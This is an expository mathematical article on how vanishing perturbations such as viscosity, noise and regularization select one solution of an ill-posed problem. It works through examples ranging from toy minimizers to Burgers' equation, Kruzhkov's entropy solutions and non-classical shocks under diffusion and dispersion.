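# Vanishing perturbations as a way to select one answer: shocks, noisy dynamics, games and deterministic agents

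## Deterministic problems with several answers, and the method of vanishing perturbations

A deterministic problem has no element of chance in its statement, but it can still have several answers or none. It may be an equation to solve, a quantity to minimize, or a rule that turns the present state of a system into the next one. In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Many natural problems fail this test. A standard remedy is to alter the problem slightly, solve the altered version, and let the alteration shrink to zero. This method is used in the theory of shock waves, optimal control, noisy and chaotic dynamics, magnetism, and game theory, and to study how a deterministic agent can value an action it is certain not to take.

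### How a problem can leave its answer open

The simplest case of a problem that doesn't determine one answer is an equation with several solutions. For example, x² = 1 has the solutions +1 and −1 and doesn't favor either. A differential equation can also have several solutions. It specifies a system's velocity at each position, and a solution is a path that has the specified velocity at every instant. If the velocities at nearby positions differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them (the Lipschitz condition), only one solution leaves each starting point. If the velocity varies more sharply than that, several solutions can leave the same point.

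A problem can also have several equilibria, meaning states that persist once reached. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, since neither driver gains by switching alone.

The ratio 0/0 has the same problem. The equation a/b = c means that c times b equals a, and if a and b are both zero, every number c satisfies this. The probability of A given B becomes 0/0 when B has probability zero, because it is defined as the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B.

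### Perturb, solve, take the limit

Hiriart-Urruty, López and Volle (2011), in *The ε-strategy in variational analysis*, list several reasons not to tackle a problem directly: it may have no solution, what counts as a solution may be ambiguous, or there may be several solutions, of which one is clearly the right one on physical grounds. They call their three-step alternative the ε-strategy.

1. Replace the problem by a family of modified problems, indexed by a small number ε > 0, that returns the original problem at ε = 0. This is a perturbation family.
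2. Solve the modified problem for each ε. A useful modification leaves it with a single solution.
3. Let ε go to 0 and follow the solution.

A small example shows most of what can happen. The function f(x) = (x² − 1)² is zero at −1 and at +1 and positive everywhere else, so the instruction "find the minimizer of f" has two answers. Now add εx. Since f takes the same value at x and at −x, the new function is lower at −x than at x for every positive x, by exactly 2εx. Its minimizer must therefore be negative. Write it as −r. The new function equals −ε at the point −1, and the minimizer does at least as well, so

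(r² − 1)² − εr ≤ −ε, which rearranges to (r − 1)²(r + 1)² ≤ ε(r − 1).

The left side cannot be negative, so r is at least 1. If r = 1, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, dividing by r − 1 gives r − 1 ≤ ε/(r + 1)² ≤ ε/4. The minimizer thus lies between −1 − ε/4 and −1, and converges to −1 as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1, the minimizer is near −1.012, where the new function is about −0.101. The lowest value near +1 is about +0.099.

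Subtracting εx instead of adding it makes the minimizer converge to +1. Adding εx² does not select one minimizer. The new function depends on x only through x² and is lowest at x² = 1 − ε/2, so it has two minimizers, one on each side of zero, for every small ε. The perturbation has the same left-right symmetry as the original problem, so it cannot break the tie.

Selection is the name for what εx achieves: the limit as ε goes to 0 singles out one solution of the original problem, or, in cases that come up below, one probability distribution over its solutions. A limit is noise-independent if it is the same for every perturbation in a stated class. The words "in a stated class" matter, and the example shows why. Add εg(x), where g is any bounded continuous function, and let x_ε be a minimizer of the sum. For either original minimizer z,

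f(x_ε) + εg(x_ε) ≤ f(z) + εg(z).

Since f is never lower at x_ε than at z, the inequality implies g(x_ε) ≤ g(z). It also implies that f(x_ε) tends to zero as ε shrinks, so x_ε must approach −1 or +1, whichever has the lower g. The limit −1 is therefore noise-independent over the class of all such g with g(−1) < g(+1), but not over the class of all bounded continuous g. Attouch (1996), in *Viscosity solutions of minimization problems*, proved a rule of this form in a much more general setting: the limit minimizes the added criterion among all solutions of the original problem.

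A vanishing perturbation works as a tie-breaker, so the limit depends on which of g(−1) and g(+1) is lower, however small the gap. If g(−1) is lower by a millionth, the limit is −1, just as it would be if g(−1) were lower by a million.

If the original problem has no solution, the limit cannot select one, but it may still be informative. Hiriart-Urruty and colleagues give the example of minimizing the integral of |(u′)² − 1| + u² over functions u on the interval from 0 to 1. The integral is small if the slope is always +1 or −1 and u stays near zero. A fine sawtooth brings it as close to zero as one likes, but no function reaches zero, because u would have to be zero everywhere, which makes its slope zero and the integral 1. As ε shrinks, functions whose integral is at most ε converge to u = 0. This limit is a poor answer to the original problem but the exact answer to a relaxed version in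 which slopes between −1 and +1 add nothing to the integral.

### What the limit can turn out to be

In the best case, every perturbation in a reasonable class leads to the same limit, so the choice among them does not affect the answer. In the toy problem, εx and −εx lead to different limits, so the answer depends on which perturbation is used.

The minimizer may also have no limit. If the added term is ε sin(1/ε) x, its coefficient shrinks to zero like the others, but it changes sign infinitely often on the way, so the minimizer keeps jumping between points near −1 and points near +1.

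The same family can also produce a random limit. Suppose ε is uniformly distributed between 0 and a small number η. As η shrinks, sin(1/ε) becomes equally likely to be positive or negative, so the minimizer ends up near −1 or near +1 with probability one half each. Any fixed distribution with a density, rescaled to the interval from 0 to η, gives the same result. Without a density, the result can change. If ε takes only values at which sin(1/ε) = 1, for example, the limit is −1 with certainty. A random limit may therefore be noise-independent over one class of distributions but not over a wider one. For random limits, the selection question is which solutions survive in the limit and with what probability, as Flandoli and Högele (2014) formulate it in *A solution selection problem with small symmetric stable perturbations*.

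*Singular Limits* (Berry, 2002) gives an optical counterpart. When two flashlights shine on a wall, their light waves interfere, so the intensity varies across the wall between 0 and 4 times that of a single beam. The bright and dark fringes get narrower as the wavelength shrinks. The intensity at any one point never settles, so strictly the limit does not exist. But the average over any patch that an eye or a detector could resolve is twice the intensity of a single beam, as we would expect from two flashlights.

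*Wave collapse proliferation as a mechanism for anomalous dissipation and spontaneous stochasticity* (Ruffenach, 2026) studies a wave equation that shows several of these outcomes at once. Without perturbation, a smooth wave focuses to a point in finite time and its height becomes infinite. The equation has one solution up to that moment but does not determine what happens afterwards. Ruffenach prevented the collapse in two ways, with a small viscosity and with a cap on the focusing effect, and ran simulations in which each perturbation shrank toward zero. In the limit, the wave still loses a finite amount of mass with viscosity but none with the cap. Neither perturbation leads to a single wave, because the state after the collapse time keeps changing as the perturbation shrinks. Ruffenach then added randomness that vanishes along with the perturbation. Slightly random starting conditions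 led to a stable probability distribution, while a slightly random perturbation parameter gave no clear sign of convergence. This is numerical evidence, not proof, but it suggests that the existence of a limit can depend on where the randomness enters.

*Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (Mailybaev and Moriconi, 2026) describes a toy model of turbulence whose random limit provably does not depend on the noise. The model has infinitely many variables, one for each length scale, and each scale is half the size of the one before. Every variable updates from its own value and that of the next smaller scale, and smaller scales update proportionally faster. An influence takes times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on to pass between successive scales. These times add up to 2, so an influence can arrive from infinitely small scales in finite time, and the starting values at all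 scales therefore do not determine the future. Cutting the model off at some smallest scale and adding random noise there gives it a unique random evolution. As the cutoff moves to ever smaller scales, that evolution converges to a random process that is the same for every noise whose distribution has a density.

### Noise, long times and the order of limits

Many perturbations of moving systems are random pushes, and the standard model of a random push is Brownian motion. This is a continuous random path whose change over any time interval is normally distributed with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval, independently of what happened before. A stochastic differential equation adds such pushes to an ordinary one:

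dX = b(X) dt + ε dW.

Here b is the deterministic velocity, W is Brownian motion, and ε is the noise amplitude. Over a short time h, the state X moves by about b(X)h plus a random amount with variance ε²h. When ε = 0, the equation reduces to the ordinary differential equation.

A system with noise never comes to rest, so we describe its long-run behavior by how often it visits each state. A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leaves unchanged. Take a system with two states, A and B, which in each step jumps from A to B with probability 2ε and from B to A with probability ε. For every small ε > 0, the only stationary distribution puts 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B, since a probability of 2ε/3 then flows in each direction per step. At ε = 0 nothing moves, and every distribution is stationary. The perturbation therefore selects one of infinitely many stationary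 distributions. The selection depends on the ratio of the two jump probabilities, which becomes 0/0 at ε = 0. Equal jump probabilities would select 1/2 and 1/2.

The same system shows why the order of two limits can matter. If it starts in A, it is in B after t steps with probability (2/3)(1 − (1 − 3ε)^t). This probability goes to 0 as ε goes to 0 with t fixed, but to 2/3 as t goes to infinity with ε fixed. If t equals s/ε for some positive constant s, it goes to (2/3)(1 − e^(−3s)) as ε goes to 0, which can be anything between 0 and 2/3 depending on s. A phrase like "the long-run behavior for vanishing noise" therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify which limit comes first, or how fast each runs. Sometimes the order doesn't matter. *Selection principle for Weak KAM solutions on $\mathbb{R}^n$ via large deviation principle* (Gao and Han, 2026) proves that the long-time and zero-noise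 limits can be exchanged for a class of stochastic differential equations, under extra smoothness assumptions and for suitably prepared starting distributions.

The same issue can arise from two small effects, even without a long time span. For a two-dimensional fluid, *Vanishing viscosity non-unique solutions to the forced 2D Euler Equations* (2025) establishes a sharp threshold for the size ε of a second perturbation, proportional to a fixed power of the viscosity. Vanishing viscosity selects a single, radially symmetric flow when ε is below this threshold, but produces several flows when ε is at the threshold.

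### Two reasons to perturb

Sometimes the perturbation is a real physical effect. No fluid has zero viscosity, and Ruffenach points out that nobody directly observes the idealized equation without it. For the lowest layer of the atmosphere, Mailybaev and Moriconi put the relative strength of viscosity at about 10⁻⁸, that of thermal noise at about 10⁻³⁸, and the molecular scale at about 10⁻¹⁰ of the large-scale flow. On this reading, the limit is a convenient approximation to a system with a definite, small ε. If different perturbations give different limits, we can use measurements to choose between them. Viscosity is the natural choice for a fluid, and a cap on focusing is the natural choice for light in an optical material. Noise-independence is still valuable, because nobody knows every microscopic detail. Galeati, Giovagnini and Sorella (2026) give a related argument that does not require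 knowing the exact perturbation. In *Non-selection of Lagrangian trajectories in the zero-noise limit*, they note that solutions obtained by adding noise and then removing it should be stable under small disturbances, and so more likely to appear in realistic models.

In other work, someone adds the perturbation to define or compute an answer. For example, every point on the line x + y = 1 minimizes (x + y − 1)². Adding ε(x² + y²) with ε > 0 gives a unique minimizer, with both coordinates equal to 1/(2 + ε). As ε goes to 0, it converges to (1/2, 1/2), the solution closest to the origin. This is Tikhonov regularization. Adding ε(x² + 4y²) instead gives the limit (4/5, 1/5), so the selected solution depends on a term that was not part of the original problem. Abbas (2015), in *An asymptotic viscosity selection result for the regularized Newton dynamic*, gives an engineer's reason for adding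 a perturbation: one equilibrium may be preferable for physical, economic or design reasons, and a vanishing extra force can steer a system there from any starting point.

Such a force must not vanish too quickly. On a flat stretch, where the original problem exerts no force, the extra force alone moves the state, by dx/dt = −ε(t)x, and the distance from the target is multiplied by exp(−∫ε(t)dt). If ε(t) = 1/t from time 1 on, the integral diverges and the state reaches the target in the limit. If ε(t) = 1/t², the integral is 1 in the limit, and the distance shrinks only to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its initial value. *Regularized extragradient method for structured bilevel optimization in continuous and discrete time* (Bot, Chenchene and Hulett, 2026) describes how, for a wide class of problems, the added term must fade slowly enough to influence which solution is chosen and fast enough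 that the final state solves the original problem.

A designer wants the answer to depend on the perturbation, because the added term expresses the designer's goal. This dependence is a drawback when the perturbation is supposed to define an answer that the original problem left undefined. For example, 3ε/ε and ε²/ε are both perturbations of 0/0, but as ε tends to 0, the first tends to 3 and the second to 0. Unless a real effect or a stated purpose favors one of them, 0/0 remains undefined.

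## Shock waves in a single conservation law

In the simplest model of a shock wave, vanishing viscosity selects one solution out of infinitely many. Many other perturbations select the same one, and the proofs show which properties of a perturbation matter for the selection.

### How smooth solutions break down

Suppose particles move along a line and exert no forces on one another. Let u(t, x) be the velocity of the particle at position x at time t. By the chain rule, a particle's acceleration is u_t + u u_x, where subscripts stand for partial derivatives. Without forces the acceleration is zero, so

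u_t + u u_x = 0.

This is Burgers' equation without viscosity. The physicist J. M. Burgers proposed the viscous version in 1948 as a toy model of turbulence, and Drivas (2026) still uses it for that purpose in *Mathematical Theorems on Turbulence*. The inviscid equation is equivalent to u_t + (u²/2)_x = 0, which is a conservation law because the total amount of u in an interval changes only through the flux u²/2 at the two ends. Other conservation laws have the form u_t + f(u)_x = 0 with a different flux f.

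Each particle keeps its initial velocity, so a particle that starts at a with velocity u₀(a) reaches x = a + t u₀(a) at time t. Where u₀ decreases, faster particles start behind slower ones and catch up with them. Along the path of the particle from a, the slope of u is

u_x = u₀′(a) / (1 + t u₀′(a)).

If u₀′(a) is negative, this becomes infinite at t = −1/u₀′(a). For u₀(x) = −sin x, the slope is most negative at x = 0, where it equals −1, so the smooth solution breaks down there at t = 1. Drivas proves that, for particles on a circle, every solution with a continuous, non-constant starting velocity eventually becomes discontinuous.

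### Too many weak solutions

To continue the solution past the breakdown, we have to allow jumps. A weak solution satisfies the conservation law in integrated form, meaning that the total amount of u in every interval grows at a rate equal to the flux at the left end minus the flux at the right end. This determines the speed s of a jump. If u equals u⁻ to the left of the jump and u⁺ to the right, the total grows at the rate s(u⁻ − u⁺). Setting this equal to the flux difference (u⁻)²/2 − (u⁺)²/2 gives s = (u⁻ + u⁺)/2, the average of the two velocities.

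The same starting data can still allow more than one weak solution. Let u start at 0 for x < 0 and at 1 for x > 0. One weak solution keeps the jump and moves it to the right at speed 1/2. Another is a fan, with u = 0 for x < 0, u = x/t for 0 < x < t, and u = 1 for x > t. In the middle region u_t = −x/t² and u u_x = x/t², so the equation holds. There are infinitely many others, since for any m between 0 and 1 we can combine a jump from 0 to m at speed m/2 with a jump from m to 1, to its right, at speed (1 + m)/2. The starting data do not determine u for 0 < x < t because the particles on the left stay still and those on the right move away, so none of them enters that region.

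The reversed data, 1 on the left and 0 on the right, also have infinitely many weak solutions. Cockburn (2003), in *Continuous dependence and error estimation for viscosity methods*, constructs them for a model of road traffic, and the construction carries over to Burgers' equation. For each δ > 0, one solution takes the values 1, −δ, 1 + δ and 0 from left to right, with jumps at speeds (1 − δ)/2, 1/2 and (1 + δ)/2. Each jump moves at the average of the values of u on either side of it. All three jumps start at x = 0, so the initial data are a single step from 1 to 0.

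In Cockburn's traffic model, u is the density of cars, and the full equation includes a small term for drivers who slow down when they see denser traffic ahead. This term is negligible on most of the road but important where the density changes sharply. Dropping it everywhere removes the information that would have singled out one solution.

### The shock profile and the energy it loses

With viscosity, the equation becomes u_t + u u_x = εu_xx, where ε is now the viscosity. For every ε > 0 and every bounded starting velocity, there is exactly one solution, and it is smooth at all later times. To find what replaces the jump from 1 to 0, look for a wave of fixed shape that moves at speed 1/2. Write u = U(z) with z = x − t/2. Substituting this and integrating once gives εU′ = −U(1 − U)/2, which has the solution

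u = ½(1 − tanh((x − t/2)/4ε)).

This wave falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a distance of about 8.8ε, so it converges to the jump as ε shrinks. No such wave rises from 0 to 1, because the equation for U makes the slope negative whenever U is between 0 and 1.

Viscosity also dissipates energy. If ½u² is the energy per unit length, the loss per unit time is ε∫u_x² dx. For the travelling wave this is

ε∫(U′)² dz = ∫₀¹ ½U(1 − U) dU = 1/12,

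whatever the value of ε. A tenfold reduction in viscosity makes the wave ten times as steep and ten times as narrow. The integral of u_x² therefore grows tenfold, which cancels the reduction.

If we set ε = 0 from the start, smooth solutions lose no energy, because multiplying Burgers' equation by u gives the energy conservation law (u²/2)_t + (u³/3)_x = 0. A jump cannot conserve both u and energy. In an interval around the jump from 1 to 0, energy flows in at the rate 1/3, but the energy inside grows only at the rate 1/4, since the jump moves at speed 1/2 and the fluid behind it has energy 1/2 per unit length. The missing 1/12 equals the viscous loss. Conservation of u determines the speed of the jump, and the speed determines how much energy is lost, which is why the amount doesn't depend on ε.

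The same calculation for the upward jump from 0 to 1 gives an energy gain of 1/12. *Spontaneous Stochasticity and Anomalous Dissipation for Burgers Equation* (Eyink and Drivas, 2014) points out that a jump changes the energy at the rate (u⁺ − u⁻)³/12, so downward jumps lose energy and upward jumps create it. *Nonuniqueness and Turbulence* relates this to the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that a shock should dissipate mechanical energy, not create it. A viscous term with a positive coefficient dissipates energy, as the law requires.

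The loss can eventually use up all the energy, even though the equation contains no viscosity. Drivas gives the example of a sawtooth wave on a circle of length 2L, which rises with slope 1/t and has a single downward jump of size 2L/t. Its energy is L³/(3t²), which falls at the rate 2L³/(3t³), one twelfth of the cube of the jump.

Shocks also destroy information about the past. Suppose u starts at 1 for x < 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 from there on. All the particles that start between 0 and 1 meet at x = 1 at time 1, and u becomes a jump from 1 to 0. The same jump starting at x = 1/2 and moving at speed 1/2 also reaches x = 1 at time 1, so the two solutions are identical from then on. *Solution by convex minimization of the Cauchy problem for hyperbolic systems* (2017) describes it as a general property of the solutions that viscosity selects that the present determines the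 future but, after a shock, no longer determines the past. Particle histories are also ambiguous. Eyink and Drivas construct infinitely many random processes that trace particles back in time from a shock, all consistent with the same u.

### An explicit formula for the limit

The travelling wave covers only one choice of starting data. In 1950 Eberhard Hopf solved the viscous equation for general data, as Julian Cole did independently at about the same time. The substitution u = −2εφ_x/φ turns it into the heat equation φ_t = εφ_xx, which has a known solution. In terms of u, the result is a weighted average of (x − y)/t over all starting points y, with weights proportional to exp(−G(y)/2ε), where

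G(y) = (x − y)²/(2t) + ∫₀^y u₀(z) dz.

The fraction (x − y)/t is the velocity that would take a particle from y to x in time t. As ε shrinks, the weights concentrate where G is lowest. *Global entropy solutions of the Cauchy problem for the Burgers equation* (2026) shows that G has a unique minimizer at almost every point. At those points, u converges to (x − y)/t, where y is the minimizer. Where u₀ is continuous, setting G′(y) = 0 gives x = y + t u₀(y), so a particle starting at the minimizer would reach x at time t if nothing stopped it. If several particles would reach x at that time, the limit is the velocity of the one whose starting point has the lowest G.

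The formula gives the limit in both examples. For the data 1 then 0, two particles could reach a point x between 0 and t. The first starts at x − t with velocity 1 and has G = x − t/2. The second starts at x with velocity 0 and has G = 0. The first has the lower G when x < t/2, so the jump is at x = t/2. For the data 0 then 1, no particle reaches the points between 0 and t, and G is lowest at the corner y = 0. The velocity there is x/t, so the limit is the fan.

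In 1957 Peter Lax extended the minimization formula to other strictly convex fluxes. In the same period Olga Oleinik characterized the limit by a bound on its slope. For Burgers' equation, w = u_x satisfies w_t + u w_x + w² = εw_xx. At the point where w is largest, w_x is zero and w_xx is not positive, so the maximum M satisfies dM/dt ≤ −M², which gives M ≤ 1/t. The bound doesn't contain ε, so it also holds in the limit, where it rules out upward jumps but allows downward ones and the fan. Oleinik proved that for a uniformly convex flux only one weak solution satisfies a bound of this kind (Cao and Chen, 2022, *Minimal Entropy Conditions for Scalar Conservation Laws with General Convex Fluxes*).

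### Entropy inequalities

Energy is one of many quantities that viscosity can only reduce. Let η be a smooth convex function and choose q so that q′ = η′f′. Multiplying u_t + f(u)_x = εu_xx by η′(u) gives

η(u)_t + q(u)_x = ε η(u)_xx − ε η″(u) u_x².

The first term on the right vanishes in the limit. To see this, multiply it by a smooth test function that is zero outside a bounded region, and integrate. Two integrations by parts move both derivatives onto the test function, which leaves ε times a bounded quantity. The second term need not vanish, as the loss of 1/12 shows, but it is never positive. If the viscous solutions converge, their limit therefore satisfies

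η(u)_t + q(u)_x ≤ 0 for every convex η,

again in integrated form. These are the entropy inequalities, and a weak solution that satisfies all of them is an entropy solution. The name comes from gas dynamics, although with this sign convention the mathematical entropy falls where the physical entropy rises.

### Kruzhkov's theorem

In 1970 Stanislav Kruzhkov proved that the inequalities derived from viscosity leave a single solution, as selection requires, for any smooth flux and in any number of space dimensions. His central result, L¹ contraction, is that the total distance ∫|u − v| dx between two entropy solutions u and v never increases.

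The contraction is easiest to see with viscosity. Let w = u − v, and take an interval where w is positive inside and zero at both ends. Since u = v at the ends, the fluxes of u and v cancel there. The slope of w is at least zero at the left end and at most zero at the right end, so viscosity can only carry w out of the interval. The integral of w over the interval therefore cannot grow. The same argument applies with signs reversed where w is negative, and summing over all the intervals gives the contraction.

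This argument covers limits of viscous solutions, but a function might satisfy the entropy inequalities without being such a limit. Kruzhkov excluded this with a method now known as doubling of variables. It uses the entropies |u − k|, for which the inequality is

|u − k|_t + [sgn(u − k)(f(u) − f(k))]_x ≤ 0 for every constant k.

Evaluate u at (t, x) and v at a separate point (s, y). As t and x vary, v(s, y) stays constant, so it can serve as k in the inequality for u. In the same way, u(t, x) can serve as k in the inequality for v. Add the two inequalities, and integrate against a test function that is zero unless (s, y) is close to (t, x). As the two points merge, the result is

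|u − v|_t + [sgn(u − v)(f(u) − f(v))]_x ≤ 0.

Integrating over x removes the second term and leaves the contraction. If u and v start from the same data, the distance between them starts at zero and stays zero, so there is at most one entropy solution. Kruzhkov proved that one exists by taking the limit of vanishing viscosity.

The same method gives an error estimate. Cockburn credits Nikolai Kuznetsov with showing in 1976 that the total distance between the viscous solution and its limit at time t is at most a constant times √(εt). At individual points the error can be larger. *The Inviscid Limit of Viscous Burgers through Shock Formation and Development* (Wang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) follows a shock from its formation for a short time. It bounds the error by a term of order ε^(1/4), plus a term that matters only within a layer around the shock. At time t after the shock forms, this layer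 is about ε/√t wide.

### Other perturbations, same limit

The simplest variation is a viscosity that depends on the state, ε(b(u)u_x)_x with b bounded above and below by positive constants. The derivation of the entropy inequalities barely changes, because the dissipation term becomes −εb(u)η″(u)u_x², which is still never positive. LeFloch and Mishra explain in *Numerical methods with controlled dissipation for small-scale dependent shocks* that the solutions converge to the same entropy solution for every such b. In *Quasilinear viscous approximations to scalar conservation laws*, Mondal, Sivaji Ganesh and Baskar (2016) prove convergence in a bounded region with u = 0 on the boundary.

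The shape of the shock layer depends on b. For the wave from 1 to 0, the equation becomes εb(U)U′ = −U(1 − U)/2. But the dissipation ε∫b(U)(U′)² dz is still 1/12, since b drops out when we substitute for εb(U)U′. The difference between perturbations is visible only at very small scales. Bressan, Caravenna and Shen (2026) prove in *Local Asymptotic Patterns for Viscous Approximations of Conservation Laws* that, for constant viscosity and a uniformly convex flux, magnifying space and time around a shock by 1/ε recovers the viscous travelling wave as ε → 0.

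Droniou (2003), in *Vanishing Non-Local Regularization of a Scalar Conservation Law*, replaces viscosity with fractional diffusion, which damps a wave of frequency ξ at a rate proportional to |ξ|^λ, with λ between 1 and 2, instead of the |ξ|² of ordinary diffusion. Because fractional diffusion is non-local, the rate of change at a point depends on u everywhere, and the identity with η″(u)u_x² is no longer available. Droniou instead uses the fact that, over a short time, fractional diffusion replaces u at each point by a weighted average of its values, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of this average is at most the average of the convex function. Droniou alternates short steps of diffusion with short steps of the conservation law, and derives approximate entropy inequalities for every convex η. Kruzhkov's doubling of variables then shows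 that the limit is the entropy solution, with no convexity condition on the flux. For integrable starting data of bounded variation, the error is of order ε^(1/λ), which Droniou shows is optimal. This rate is √ε for ordinary viscosity and close to ε when λ is close to 1.

With ordinary or fractional diffusion, a solution that starts above another stays above it. This comparison principle fails for hyperviscosity, which uses a higher derivative such as −εu_xxxx. It fails even for u_t = −u_xxxx, which has no flux. Suppose u starts non-negative and equals x⁴ near x = 0. At x = 0, u = 0 and u_t = −24, so u immediately falls below the zero solution, even though it started at or above it everywhere. The corresponding weighted average has some negative weights, so Jensen's inequality fails, and so does the L¹ contraction for the perturbed equation.

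Tadmor (2004), in *Burgers' Equation with Vanishing Hyper-Viscosity*, recovers the entropy solution by another route, for periodic solutions and a convex flux. Multiplying the equation by u still gives an energy loss, which is ε∫u_xx² dx in the fourth-order case. The main danger is that ever finer oscillations persist as ε shrinks. The average of u² would then differ from the square of the average of u, and the limit might not solve the conservation law. Tadmor rules this out with compensated compactness, a method by Luc Tartar and François Murat that combines bounds on the production of u and u² with the curvature of the flux. The limit is then a weak solution that satisfies the entropy inequality for η = u²/2. If the flux is uniformly convex, this inequality alone identifies the entropy solution. Cao and Chen credit this theorem to Evgeny Panov and extend it to general convex fluxes. They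 also note that one inequality is not enough without convexity.

Tadmor's result is also weaker than Droniou's because it assumes that the perturbed solutions stay within fixed bounds as ε shrinks. Ordinary viscosity guarantees this, because it never raises the maximum of u or lowers the minimum, but Tadmor left open whether hyperviscosity does too. He also left open whether the perturbation −εu_xx − ε³u_xxxx, in which the second-order term amplifies waves and only the fourth-order term damps them, gives the entropy solution in the limit.

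### Why the choice of perturbation drops out

Cockburn gives a condition that covers many perturbations. Suppose the added term is the divergence of an extra flux L, which depends on u and its gradient. If the product of L and the gradient is never negative, L reduces every convex entropy or leaves it unchanged. If the integral of |L| also goes to zero, its remaining effects disappear in the limit. State-dependent viscosity satisfies both requirements. Dispersion, which adds a third derivative, fails the first and can lead to other limits if it is strong enough. Kruzhkov's theorem doesn't extend directly to systems of conservation laws or to a flux that is discontinuous in space.

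The condition does not specify the exact form of L, and the entropy inequalities contain only u, the flux f and the convex functions η. A perturbation affects the limit only through the inequalities it imposes on the limit. If these inequalities single out one function, any two perturbations that lead to them must have the same limit, however much their solutions differ for positive ε.

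## Shock waves whose limit depends on what was neglected

Viscosity imposes entropy inequalities on the limit. Dispersion, which makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds, can invalidate all but one of them. If dispersion is strong enough compared with viscosity, the limit depends on the ratio of the two effects, even though both vanish.

### Three regimes of diffusion and dispersion

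Consider the equation

u_t + f(u)_x = εu_xx + γu_xxx,

where ε and γ both go to 0. To see which entropy inequalities survive, multiply by η′(u) as before. Dispersion then contributes some terms that vanish in the limit and one that may not, ½γη‴(u)u_x³. This term can be positive or negative. In a shock layer of width ε the slope is of order 1/ε, so the integral of the term across the layer is of order γ/ε². LeFloch (2010), in *Kinetic relations for undercompressive shock waves*, distinguishes three regimes by the size of this ratio.

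If γ is much smaller than ε², the extra term disappears and the limit satisfies all the entropy inequalities. It is therefore the entropy solution that viscosity alone selects.

If γ = δε² with δ fixed, the extra term stays of order δ as ε → 0. It is zero only when η‴ = 0, so the inequality for η = u²/2 is the only one guaranteed to hold in the limit. The solutions still converge, with mild ripples near the shocks, but the limit can depend on δ. Which inequality is guaranteed to hold also depends on the form of the dispersion. For a dispersive term δε²(c₁(u)(c₂(u)u_x)_x)_x, LeFloch shows that it is the one with η″ = c₂/c₁.

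If γ is much larger than ε², rapid oscillations develop and u converges only in local average, to a limit that may not solve the original conservation law. Peter Lax and David Levermore developed the theory of this regime in 1983 for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which is Burgers' equation with dispersion in place of viscosity. The oscillations fill a region that expands with time, rather than staying in a thin layer, as El, Hoefer and Shearer (2017) describe in *Dispersive and Diffusive-Dispersive Shock Waves for Nonconvex Conservation Laws*.

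In the middle regime, the limit can depend on δ only if the flux is not convex. For a uniformly convex flux, the limit is still the entropy solution, because one entropy inequality is enough to identify it. In Burgers' equation, for example, δ affects only the inside of the shock layer. For the jump from 1 to 0, ripples appear ahead of the shock once δ exceeds 1/2, but their width is comparable to ε, so they vanish in the limit.

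### A worked example with the flux u³

The flux u³ is concave for negative u and convex for positive u. Small disturbances travel at speed 3u², and a jump from u₋ on the left to u₊ on the right moves at speed u₋² + u₋u₊ + u₊². Let u start at 1 for x < 0 and at −1 for x > 0.

There is a weak solution for every m between −1 and −1/2. It jumps from 1 to m, stays at m, and then falls to −1 through a fan in which u = −√(x/(3t)). The jump moves at speed 1 + m + m² and the rear of the fan at 3m². The fan must stay ahead of the jump, and it does so exactly when m ≤ −1/2. The total of u²/2 falls at the rate (1 − m)³(1 + m)/4, which is never negative, so the whole family satisfies the one surviving entropy inequality. Only m = −1/2, where the fan begins at the jump, satisfies Kruzhkov's inequalities. For m = −2/3, the jump creates |u + 1/2| at the rate 1/12, which violates the inequality for k = −1/2.

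To find which m the vanishing terms select, look for a wave of fixed shape, u = w(y) with y = (x − st)/ε. Substituting this and integrating once gives

δw″ + w′ = (w − u₋)(w − u₊)(w + u₋ + u₊).

The last factor has this form because the cubic on the right has no w² term, so its three roots add up to zero. The equation also describes a ball of mass δ that rolls with friction over a landscape with hilltops at u₋ and u₊. The ball has to leave one hilltop and come to rest on the other. If the second hill is slightly too high, the ball rolls back into the valley, and if it is too low, the ball rolls over it. For a given u₋ and δ, only one value of u₊ lets the ball stop on the second hilltop.

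Try w′ = k(w − u₋)(w − u₊). Differentiating gives w″ = k²(2w − u₋ − u₊)(w − u₋)(w − u₊). After substitution, two factors cancel, which leaves

δk²(2w − u₋ − u₊) + k = w + u₋ + u₊.

Both sides must agree for every w. The coefficients of w give 2δk² = 1, and the remaining terms give k = (3/2)(u₋ + u₊). For a wave that falls from a positive u₋, k is positive, so

u₊ = −u₋ + √2/(3√δ).

For u₋ = 1, this value is below −1/2 when δ > 8/9. For smaller positive δ, friction stops the ball before it reaches a second hilltop, and the limit is the classical solution.

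| δ | Value after the jump | Speed of the jump | Speed of the fan's rear | Energy loss at the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 8/9 | −1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −2/3 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| 8 | −5/6 | 0.86 | 2.08 | 0.26 |

As δ increases from 8/9 without bound, m falls continuously from −1/2 towards −1, so almost every solution in the family is the limit for some δ. The energy loss also depends on δ, whereas in Burgers' equation it was 1/12 for every viscosity. A heavier ball loses less energy to friction, so the two hilltops must be closer in height. Dispersion alone causes no energy loss, and a front can then connect 1 directly to −1. El and colleagues identify this front as the dispersive counterpart of the new shocks.

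The sign of the dispersion also matters, because 2δk² = 1 has no real solution if δ is negative. *Dispersive shock waves and modulation theory* (2016) likewise reports these shocks for one sign of the dispersion coefficient.

These limits also violate the comparison principle. Take δ = 2 and let u start at 1 on the left and −1/2 on the right. The solution jumps down to −2/3 and then back up to −1/2 through a second, faster shock. No wave goes directly from 1 to −1/2, because the ball would roll past −1/2. The solution therefore falls below −1/2 even though it started at or above −1/2 everywhere. LeFloch describes this lack of monotonicity as the main difficulty of the theory.

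### The kinetic relation

At an ordinary shock, small disturbances reach the jump from both sides, carrying the values u₋ and u₊ from the starting data. Conservation then determines the speed. At the jump from 1 to −2/3, disturbances travel at speed 3 on the left and 4/3 on the right, while the jump moves at 7/9. Disturbances on the left therefore catch up with the jump, but those on the right move away from it, so the starting data on the right can't determine u₊. Conservation provides only one equation for two unknowns, u₊ and the speed, so another equation is needed.

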